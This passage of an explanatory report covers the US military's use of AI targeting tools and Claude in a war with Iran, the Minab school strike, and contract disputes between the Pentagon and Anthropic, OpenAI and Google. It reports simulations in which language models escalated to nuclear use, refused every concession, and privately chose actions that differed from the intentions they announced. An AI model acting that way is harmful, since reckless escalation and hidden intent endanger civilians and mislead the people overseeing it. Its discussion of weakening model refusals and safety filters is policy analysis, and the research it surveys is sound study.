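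US officials have spoken openly about Maven's role. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, praised "advanced AI tools" for helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Hudson, relying on Reuters, writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target or only that it helped plan the flight.

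Press reports and unnamed sources give conflicting accounts of Claude's role. The Decoder reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Futurism cites New York Times sources who said, more cautiously, that Claude worked with Maven to "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran, but that Claude did not draw up lists of targets. The source had an obvious interest in denying this, but the denial is compatible with the more cautious accounts, because a model can summarise the file on a site that somebody else put on the list.

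The speed did not bring victory. In July, Cooper reportedly told his superiors that the US had mostly exhausted its target list, and in November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Feldstein was criticizing the people who set the strategy. According to the former officials, the software largely did what its makers had programmed it to do.

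### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Some earlier counts were as high as about 180. The school shared a block with Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, which Just Security describes as a lawful target.

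US officials have confirmed little on the record. President Trump first blamed Iran, but by June he was saying "Mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose. Hegseth announced an investigation, which Cooper said on 19 May was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had still not directly accepted blame. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

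The press has reported much more, almost all of it from unnamed officials. In March the New York Times described a preliminary finding that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The agency's database still listed the school as part of the military compound, although a wall had separated the two for about ten years. According to The Decoder's summary, the Los Angeles Times later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but the analyst's note was in a system not linked to the targeting database.

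In July, KEYT reported that, according to members of Congress, the general in charge of the investigation had submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command had held it since. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. According to Bloomberg, the report blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and an overreliance on AI.

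That last item seems to contradict what officials had said earlier. In March they told the New York Times that the strike was "human error" whatever the investigation found about AI, and Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who compile the target lists. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, said in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that the main problem was the school's closeness to a military object. The earlier and later accounts could both be right. An analyst can leave a wrong entry in a database, and officers can then trust it because they assume the system that delivers it has checked it. Until the Pentagon publishes the report, outsiders can't tell which AI it refers to, at which step people relied on that AI too much, or whether a language model ever handled the entry for the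 school.

The companies' replies leave these questions open. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir had said there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His answer is consistent with the court's account of what Anthropic could see, since a developer that can't read the prompts can't tell whether its model contributed.

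Others have put the responsibility on the United States. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the US had committed a war crime and wrote that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

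### Language models in simulated crises

The Pentagon tests models before using them, but in July Warren complained that the department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of that testing. Outside researchers have had to rely on simulations, mostly of decisions far more serious than summarising a file.

The worry about escalation dates from 2024, when Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented countries. Over 14 simulated days, the models chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that all five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and that the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted it. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that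 the models could be more aggressive.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate game. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at once. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about it.

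| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is the share of a model's games that went at least that far. Each model filled only 14 of the 42 seats, so 7% is a single case. Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a time limit, but the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. The models could also choose from eight forms of concession, ranging from minimal to complete surrender, but none ever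 did, even when losing.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on a large set of prompts instead of in a game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, which the researchers turned into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. They recommended threats more often, and the share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

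This doesn't refute Payne, who counted whole games, each with many chances to escalate, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. The set-up of a test affects how warlike a model looks. In Jensen and colleagues' test, the average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, also found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese.

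The models' answers were also unstable, which is more worrying for everyday military use. All five runs of the same model agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness and shuffled the order of the options each time, so a more tightly configured system might be more consistent. But an officer who asks a model once and acts on the answer would not know whether asking again would have produced a different one.

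Such simulations provide little evidence about real operations. Officers don't use Maven to decide whether to start a nuclear war, and no person in these tests could reject the model's choice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their results don't show whether the models are more or less reckless than generals. They also warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare versions they tested. Newer models have since replaced several of those in both studies. None of these experiments tested whether a model would detect an outdated record about a building, the error that reportedly led to Minab.

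### Human review at speed

The case for these tools starts with how slow the older methods were. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said at a Palantir event that Project Maven failed at first, even though its software could detect cars and people, because officers were still making decisions through whiteboards, PowerPoint, paper and email, Pirate Wires reports. Putting everything in one system saved a great deal of labour. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the head of the agency that runs Maven's image recognition, said that a team of 20 had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

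More AI might also have saved the school. Albergotti points out that an internet search would have found it, since it even appeared in Iranian business listings. Language models are good at this sort of broad, tedious reading. People working without AI make terrible mistakes too. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

Maven's image recognition has been less accurate than people. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Livingstone, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software may well have improved since. The figures cover only object recognition in images, so they can't be used to judge Claude or ChatGPT.

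The more serious objection is that people can't properly check so many recommendations. Whitworth said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Nobody has published the actual staffing or review times for Iran, but Feldstein thinks the time officers had to check targets was "exceedingly small". Airwars quotes an Israeli intelligence source who described spending 20 seconds on each target that an AI system had picked out in Gaza, and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

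Experiments suggest that people may defer to machines even without that pressure. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a military scenario, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the study doesn't show how often a trained officer would defer to an AI. It does suggest that a short training course could increase over-reliance if officers finish it very confident but knowing only a little about AI.

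Mosley responds that fast decisions result from Maven's efficiency, and that commanders choose how to use the time they save. He is right that the software does not force an officer to approve a target in 20 seconds. A commander could spend the time checking each target more carefully or striking more of them. Public information about the strikes in Iran includes their number but not how much checking was done.

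Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, so suppliers don't build them. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Hudson wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

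Checking afterwards requires a record of what the software did, and the Pentagon doesn't always have one. In February 2024 a US air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer had said that machine learning helped find the targets of that night's more than 85 strikes. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi, a spokesperson said there was no indication that AI had played a part, but then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was among those the officer had described. The Pentagon's condolence letter to al-Rawi's family did not explain how he had died, and his brother says they have received no compensation.

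## Who sets the limits: usage policies against "any lawful use"

A usage policy on a developer's website binds the Pentagon only if a contract makes it binding. How it gets into a contract depends on how the Pentagon buys the model. Anthropic's restrictions applied through partners that had agreed to them and offered Claude Gov on their platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the restrictions "a purely contractual limit".

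If the Pentagon breaks a usage limit in a contract, the supplier can do little about it quickly. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that under an ordinary federal contract, the supplier usually has to keep performing while it brings a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. The claim can take months or years and normally ends in a payment. That is a poor remedy if, for example, the model was used to spy on a city, because the developer would have lost little money. The act doesn't cover other transaction agreements, so under those the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated.

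The supplier may also have a right to end the contract. OpenAI says it could do so if the Pentagon violated the terms, but it hasn't published the details. Termination comes only after the misuse, and it withdraws the model from harmless uses too. The government may also prevent it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

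A contract term that only repeats the law can still help the supplier. Tillipman points out in Washington Technology that OpenAI could not normally sue over a stranger's constitutional rights, but it could treat an illegal search with its model as a breach of its own agreement. This does little for the person searched, because the decision to complain rests with OpenAI, which wants to keep its customer.

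### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth set out to end this bargaining. In the AI strategy issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. He also told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this phrase can reasonably cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms, since a model that refuses a lawful request also limits a lawful application.

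Hegseth's main argument in the memorandum is the need for speed. He describes military AI as a race and writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the match between what a model does and what people intend it to do). He wants the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He counts testing and certification among the processes that delay new technology, and he created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

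The democratic argument came later, during the dispute with Anthropic. On 27 February Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operations. Voters can remove a president and Congress can deny him funding, but neither has comparable power over the head of a software company. Some critics of military AI share this worry, including Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who told The Intercept that private corporations were gaining power over decisions in warfare that should belong to the state.

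Pentagon officials also argued that a supplier's veto would be dangerous in combat. Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. An officer under missile attack should not have to wait for such a call. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy, and the company could not switch off a deployed model. The danger would arise only if officers honoured the restriction and had no other model for the job.

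The argument from democracy is harder to answer, but it doesn't show that a supplier must agree to every lawful use. If one company won't sell its model for a particular purpose, the government can still buy another company's, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from. Refusals would seriously restrict an elected government only if all the leading developers refused the same use.

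### Anthropic's two exceptions

The negotiation began in autumn 2025 with a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and to let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

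Amodei and Michael traded arguments and draft clauses by email from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei's case was largely technical. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user had intended. On 15 January he said that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations.

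In the lawsuit, Anthropic also argued on principle that dropping the two limits would erode the purpose for which its founders had created the company. The Pentagon can test whether a model is unreliable, and that objection lapses once the model improves, but an objection to mass surveillance gets stronger because a better model makes surveillance more thorough. Amodei had published an essay that January calling for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies. The Pentagon therefore had some reason to think that better test results would not end the disagreement.

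At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could safely do. He said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

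The emails continued after the Pentagon blacklisted the company. On 4 March, Michael wrote of the latest draft that "we are very close here". The two sides may have been closer in private than their public statements implied.

### What the other companies accepted

The table compares how the companies' terms apply to two hypothetical uses. In the first, an army intelligence unit buys location records for millions of American phones from a data broker and uses a model to identify who attended a protest. In the second, a drone picks out a vehicle and, without anyone approving the target, destroys it and kills the people inside. The full agreements are secret, so the table relies on a plain reading of the passages that the companies have published or reporters have obtained.

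| Terms | Bought phone data | Drone that selects its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two exceptions | Barred, if it counts as mass surveillance | Barred |
| OpenAI, first version | Probably allowed | Allowed if Pentagon policy allows it, though cloud hosting is an obstacle |
| OpenAI, as amended | Barred if deliberate and aimed at Americans | As in the first version |
| Google, as reported | Discouraged, with no veto | Discouraged without "appropriate" human oversight, with no veto |
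| xAI | Unknown | Unknown |

Current law on data the government buys is looser than many people would expect. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a phone's movements from the phone company. That case did not concern purchases, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it bought. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires court approval for wiretaps and similar interception, but buying a dataset is not interception. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work, leaves much of the detail on Americans' data to procedures that the agencies write and the attorney general approves.

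OpenAI's first version required the Pentagon to follow these same authorities when handling "private information" and ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of such information about Americans. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that this wording did not prevent the use of personal data from brokers. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that fills this gap by covering the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". An analyst who deliberately tracked American protesters with bought data would appear to breach the amendment.

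The amendment also has weaknesses. It forbids only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so a search for foreign agents that also profiled thousands of Americans might still be allowed. It begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman reads as leaving the Pentagon to decide how far the ban extends. And it protects only "U.S. persons and nationals". A former CIA lawyer points out in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* that this phrase omits undocumented immigrants and foreigners in the country temporarily, although the Fourth Amendment gives them some protection.

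OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had promised not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, use the models without a new agreement. This could restrict surveillance more than any definition would, but The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether the promise was in binding contract language. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not formally signed the new wording as of 3 March. In September OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflected its public limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

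The main rule for the drone is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the military must test the weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials review most new types before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need. The directive has never clearly defined "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes. An officer could arguably exercise the required judgment just once, when deciding to launch the drone.

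OpenAI's clause on weapons depends on this directive. The clause forbids using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the policy allows a drone to choose its own target, so does the clause. OpenAI maintains that the contract also fixes the law and policy as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not weaken the clause by loosening the directive. The contract cites the directive by date, which gives this reading some support, but Tillipman thinks the published excerpt doesn't settle the question. Even if OpenAI is right, the version in force at signing permits autonomous weapons.

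OpenAI's better argument is that it runs its models only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost contact with its base, as often happens when an enemy jams its signals. A drone with a working data link could in principle get its targets from a model in a data centre, though OpenAI might notice.

Google's terms are known only from press reports. Before Google signed, The Information reported that the Pentagon would get all lawful uses and that Google had proposed extra wording on surveillance and weapons. In the final text, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, both sides agree that the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human control, and "should not be used" in those ways. Google told 9to5Google that it remained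 committed to the principle. The text mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published clauses do not. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the text gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

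Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published the company's terms for classified work. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". He was talking about a rival, so this is weak evidence of what xAI signed.

None of the known terms would have prevented the strike in the clinic case. Even Anthropic's two exceptions would have allowed it, because an officer ordered the strike and the weapon was therefore not autonomous.

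### How each kind of limit can fail

A supplier can enforce a contractual limit only if it can detect a breach and prove it. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. A breach of a term allowing all lawful uses is also hard to prove, because the courts have decided few national security cases and a use may be only arguably illegal. The former CIA lawyer gives a deliberately extreme example, in which the Pentagon places autonomous drones in every country with orders to kill its leader if the software determines that this would serve American interests. The lawyer believes this should be illegal but thinks the Pentagon could make a respectable argument that it is not.

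Limits built into a model or its hosting can stop a forbidden use as it happens. The model can refuse the request, or a classifier, a separate program that sorts requests, can block it. OpenAI relies heavily on such limits and criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies. Yet software that has access only to the request may be unable to determine where a dataset came from or whose phone data it contains. These limits can also block lawful and urgent work, which is the Pentagon's complaint.

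Technical limits also last only as long as the customer tolerates them. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety software, but its contract allows all lawful purposes. It is unclear from the published text which prevails if the software blocks a lawful request. Google, according to eWeek, must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Altman told his staff he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government willing to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". The government would have much less reason to do so if a rival's model were as good and refused less.

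A statute applies no matter which model the Pentagon buys, and Hegseth's board can't waive it. But few statutes bear on either test case. Congress has banned chemical and biological weapons and has at times restricted mines, but the former CIA lawyer knows of no comparable statute on AI weapons. The surveillance laws were written for older problems, and agencies can find ways around them. Enforcement is also uncertain, because a court may refuse to hear a challenge if nobody has yet suffered harm or if it considers the use of force a matter for the president and Congress.

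### Whether contracts can do the work of law

Tillipman calls the current arrangement "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. The parties to a contract can negotiate and change it without public debate. OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their deal in a few days, then rewrote its surveillance terms after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Altman announced the new wording on social media. The administration is also cutting back the general purchasing rules, which leaves more to be decided in each contract. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to decide these questions instead.

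OpenAI replies that its contract is one of several protections, and that its software and engineers can prevent misuse, while a contract only allows misuse to be punished afterward. Tillipman grants that the safety software may be the most meaningful protection available. However, the software remains private, and other suppliers do not have to copy it.

The former CIA lawyer agrees that Congress should legislate but thinks contracts that set procedures instead of citing existing law would help in the meantime. Under such contracts, the company could review new uses of its model and withdraw it from bad ones, and people would keep a meaningful role in autonomous weapons' decisions. This would give suppliers far more influence than OpenAI's published clauses do. But a right to review new uses is close to the "approval role" that Michael cited as a reason for treating Anthropic as a risk, so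 the Pentagon is unlikely to grant it.

A defender of Hegseth's memorandum could also use Tillipman's argument to claim that, if private contracts are the wrong place to decide how the military uses AI, suppliers should accept any lawful use and leave the rest to legislators. This position is coherent, and it would be strong if the law set substantial limits on purchased data or autonomous weapons, but at present the law mostly leaves those decisions to the Pentagon.

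### The civilian clause and the defence bill

For a while, civilian agencies seemed likely to get the same terms as the Pentagon. On 6 March, the GSA proposed a clause for its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. The clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose, according to Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*. Tillipman adds that it would have prohibited systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

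Suppliers objected, and the GSA published a much revised draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes it as pulling back from the sweeping licence. The new draft also requires the government to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix a breach before ending the contract over it. According to PilieroMazza, the draft covers only contracts under which a language model processes government data, and its requirements for those contracts are more detailed than before. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The Pentagon's own rule does not depend on the GSA clause.

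Congress's best opportunity to set limits is the annual defence authorisation law, which sets military policy. The law for fiscal 2026 was mostly preparatory. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it created a steering committee on advanced AI and required a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon uses. The bill for fiscal 2027 could go further. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text based largely on a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text also drew on Senator Mark Kelly's proposal that people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

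The committee's text would make the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" a statutory duty and specify some of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The text would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee still endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's testing office would have to ensure that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts, even though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

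The bill would still let the military use a drone that selects its own target, but under firmer conditions. It would do less to restrict the use of purchased phone data. The Arms Control Association finds the bill's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

Those proposals also differ on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Kirsten Gillibrand, keeps the directive's test that the weapon can "select and engage" targets by itself. The *HALO Act* (2026), another by Adam Schiff, covers weapon systems that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Because of the word "or", it could cover software that only finds targets, if that software counts as part of a weapon system. Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, a ban the committee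 left out.

The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Stassis (2026) in *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection. Those tasks are much closer to what language models do in Maven. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to put robust limits in the final law.

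The duty to keep records could matter more to the families in the clinic case than any of the bans. If it applied to software that advises an officer, there would be evidence of what the model contributed to the strike.

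## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings

At the meeting of 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. The Pentagon would then bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it before Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

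The threats seem to contradict each other, because the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic essential to national security to compel it and a danger to national security to exclude it. Lin later treated this as evidence that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage, and her order records no government answer on the point. Anthropic complained of a similar contradiction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, because the Pentagon wanted to keep Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

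If the Pentagon objected only to the contract terms, it could reasonably have either forced Anthropic to drop them or stopped doing business with the company. But if it feared sabotage, compulsion would have increased the risk, because a resentful company would still have trained every new version of the model. The Pentagon cited both concerns, and much of the litigation was about which one had led it to act.

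### From 27 February to 6 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

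Civilian agencies quickly complied. The GSA and the government's personnel office cut off access that day, and a State Department message included instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude on 28 February, and the Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use.

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum that Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote on Monday 2 March. It contains the government's entire rationale. Michael argued that a manageable business negotiation had turned into an "unacceptable national security threat" in stages, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in operations, became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The last charge concerned a remark by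 an Anthropic executive to a contractor. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described the company raising concerns with Palantir about the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before 27 February that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

Hegseth made the formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed that a deal was very close. The fuller determination under one of the statutes did not reach the company until 19 March, according to Anthropic's D.C. Circuit brief (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while accounts of the D.C. Circuit's opinion date it to 6 March. Anthropic sued in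 both courts on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

### The two statutes

Congress passed the first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attacks through its suppliers. Just Security describes it as a narrow power to bypass normal contracting rules to protect the most sensitive military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and all agencies can use it. Lawfare knew of only one publicly reported use of either power, in September 2025, before the Anthropic case.

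| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who recommends exclusion | Senior Pentagon officials, relying on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | The agency's chief acquisition and chief information officers, who must find a "significant" risk |
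| What the secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To Congress, with a discussion of less intrusive measures | To Congress, and to the supplier in advance with a chance to respond, unless national security is urgently at stake |
| Reach | Pentagon contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | Potentially all federal contracts, though Hegseth's order covers the Pentagon's |
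| Court | Federal district courts | The D.C. Circuit only |

The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* contains the notice rule and its exception for urgency. Neither statute lets a secretary forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier, as Hegseth did on 27 February. The government later conceded that he had no statutory basis for that order.

### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

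On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order and the designation under section 3252. The administration then removed the designation and let employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Five months later, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered.

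Lin's first ground was retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment prohibits. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same punishment without those statements. Lin found evidence of the motive in what officials had said and written. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", and Michael had counted its dealings with the press as part of the risk in his memorandum.

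The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without publicizing the dispute. Lin did not believe this. The same restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and given it a top secret clearance. No official had raised a supply chain risk until the press reported the dispute. The government's lawyers had also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model no matter what rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If so, accepting the terms would not have spared Anthropic the designation, so it is hard to attribute the designation to its refusal.

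Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech by its own contractors, as they do with its employees. Lin held that this freedom covers decisions such as ending a contract, but not a campaign to cut a company off from other businesses. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

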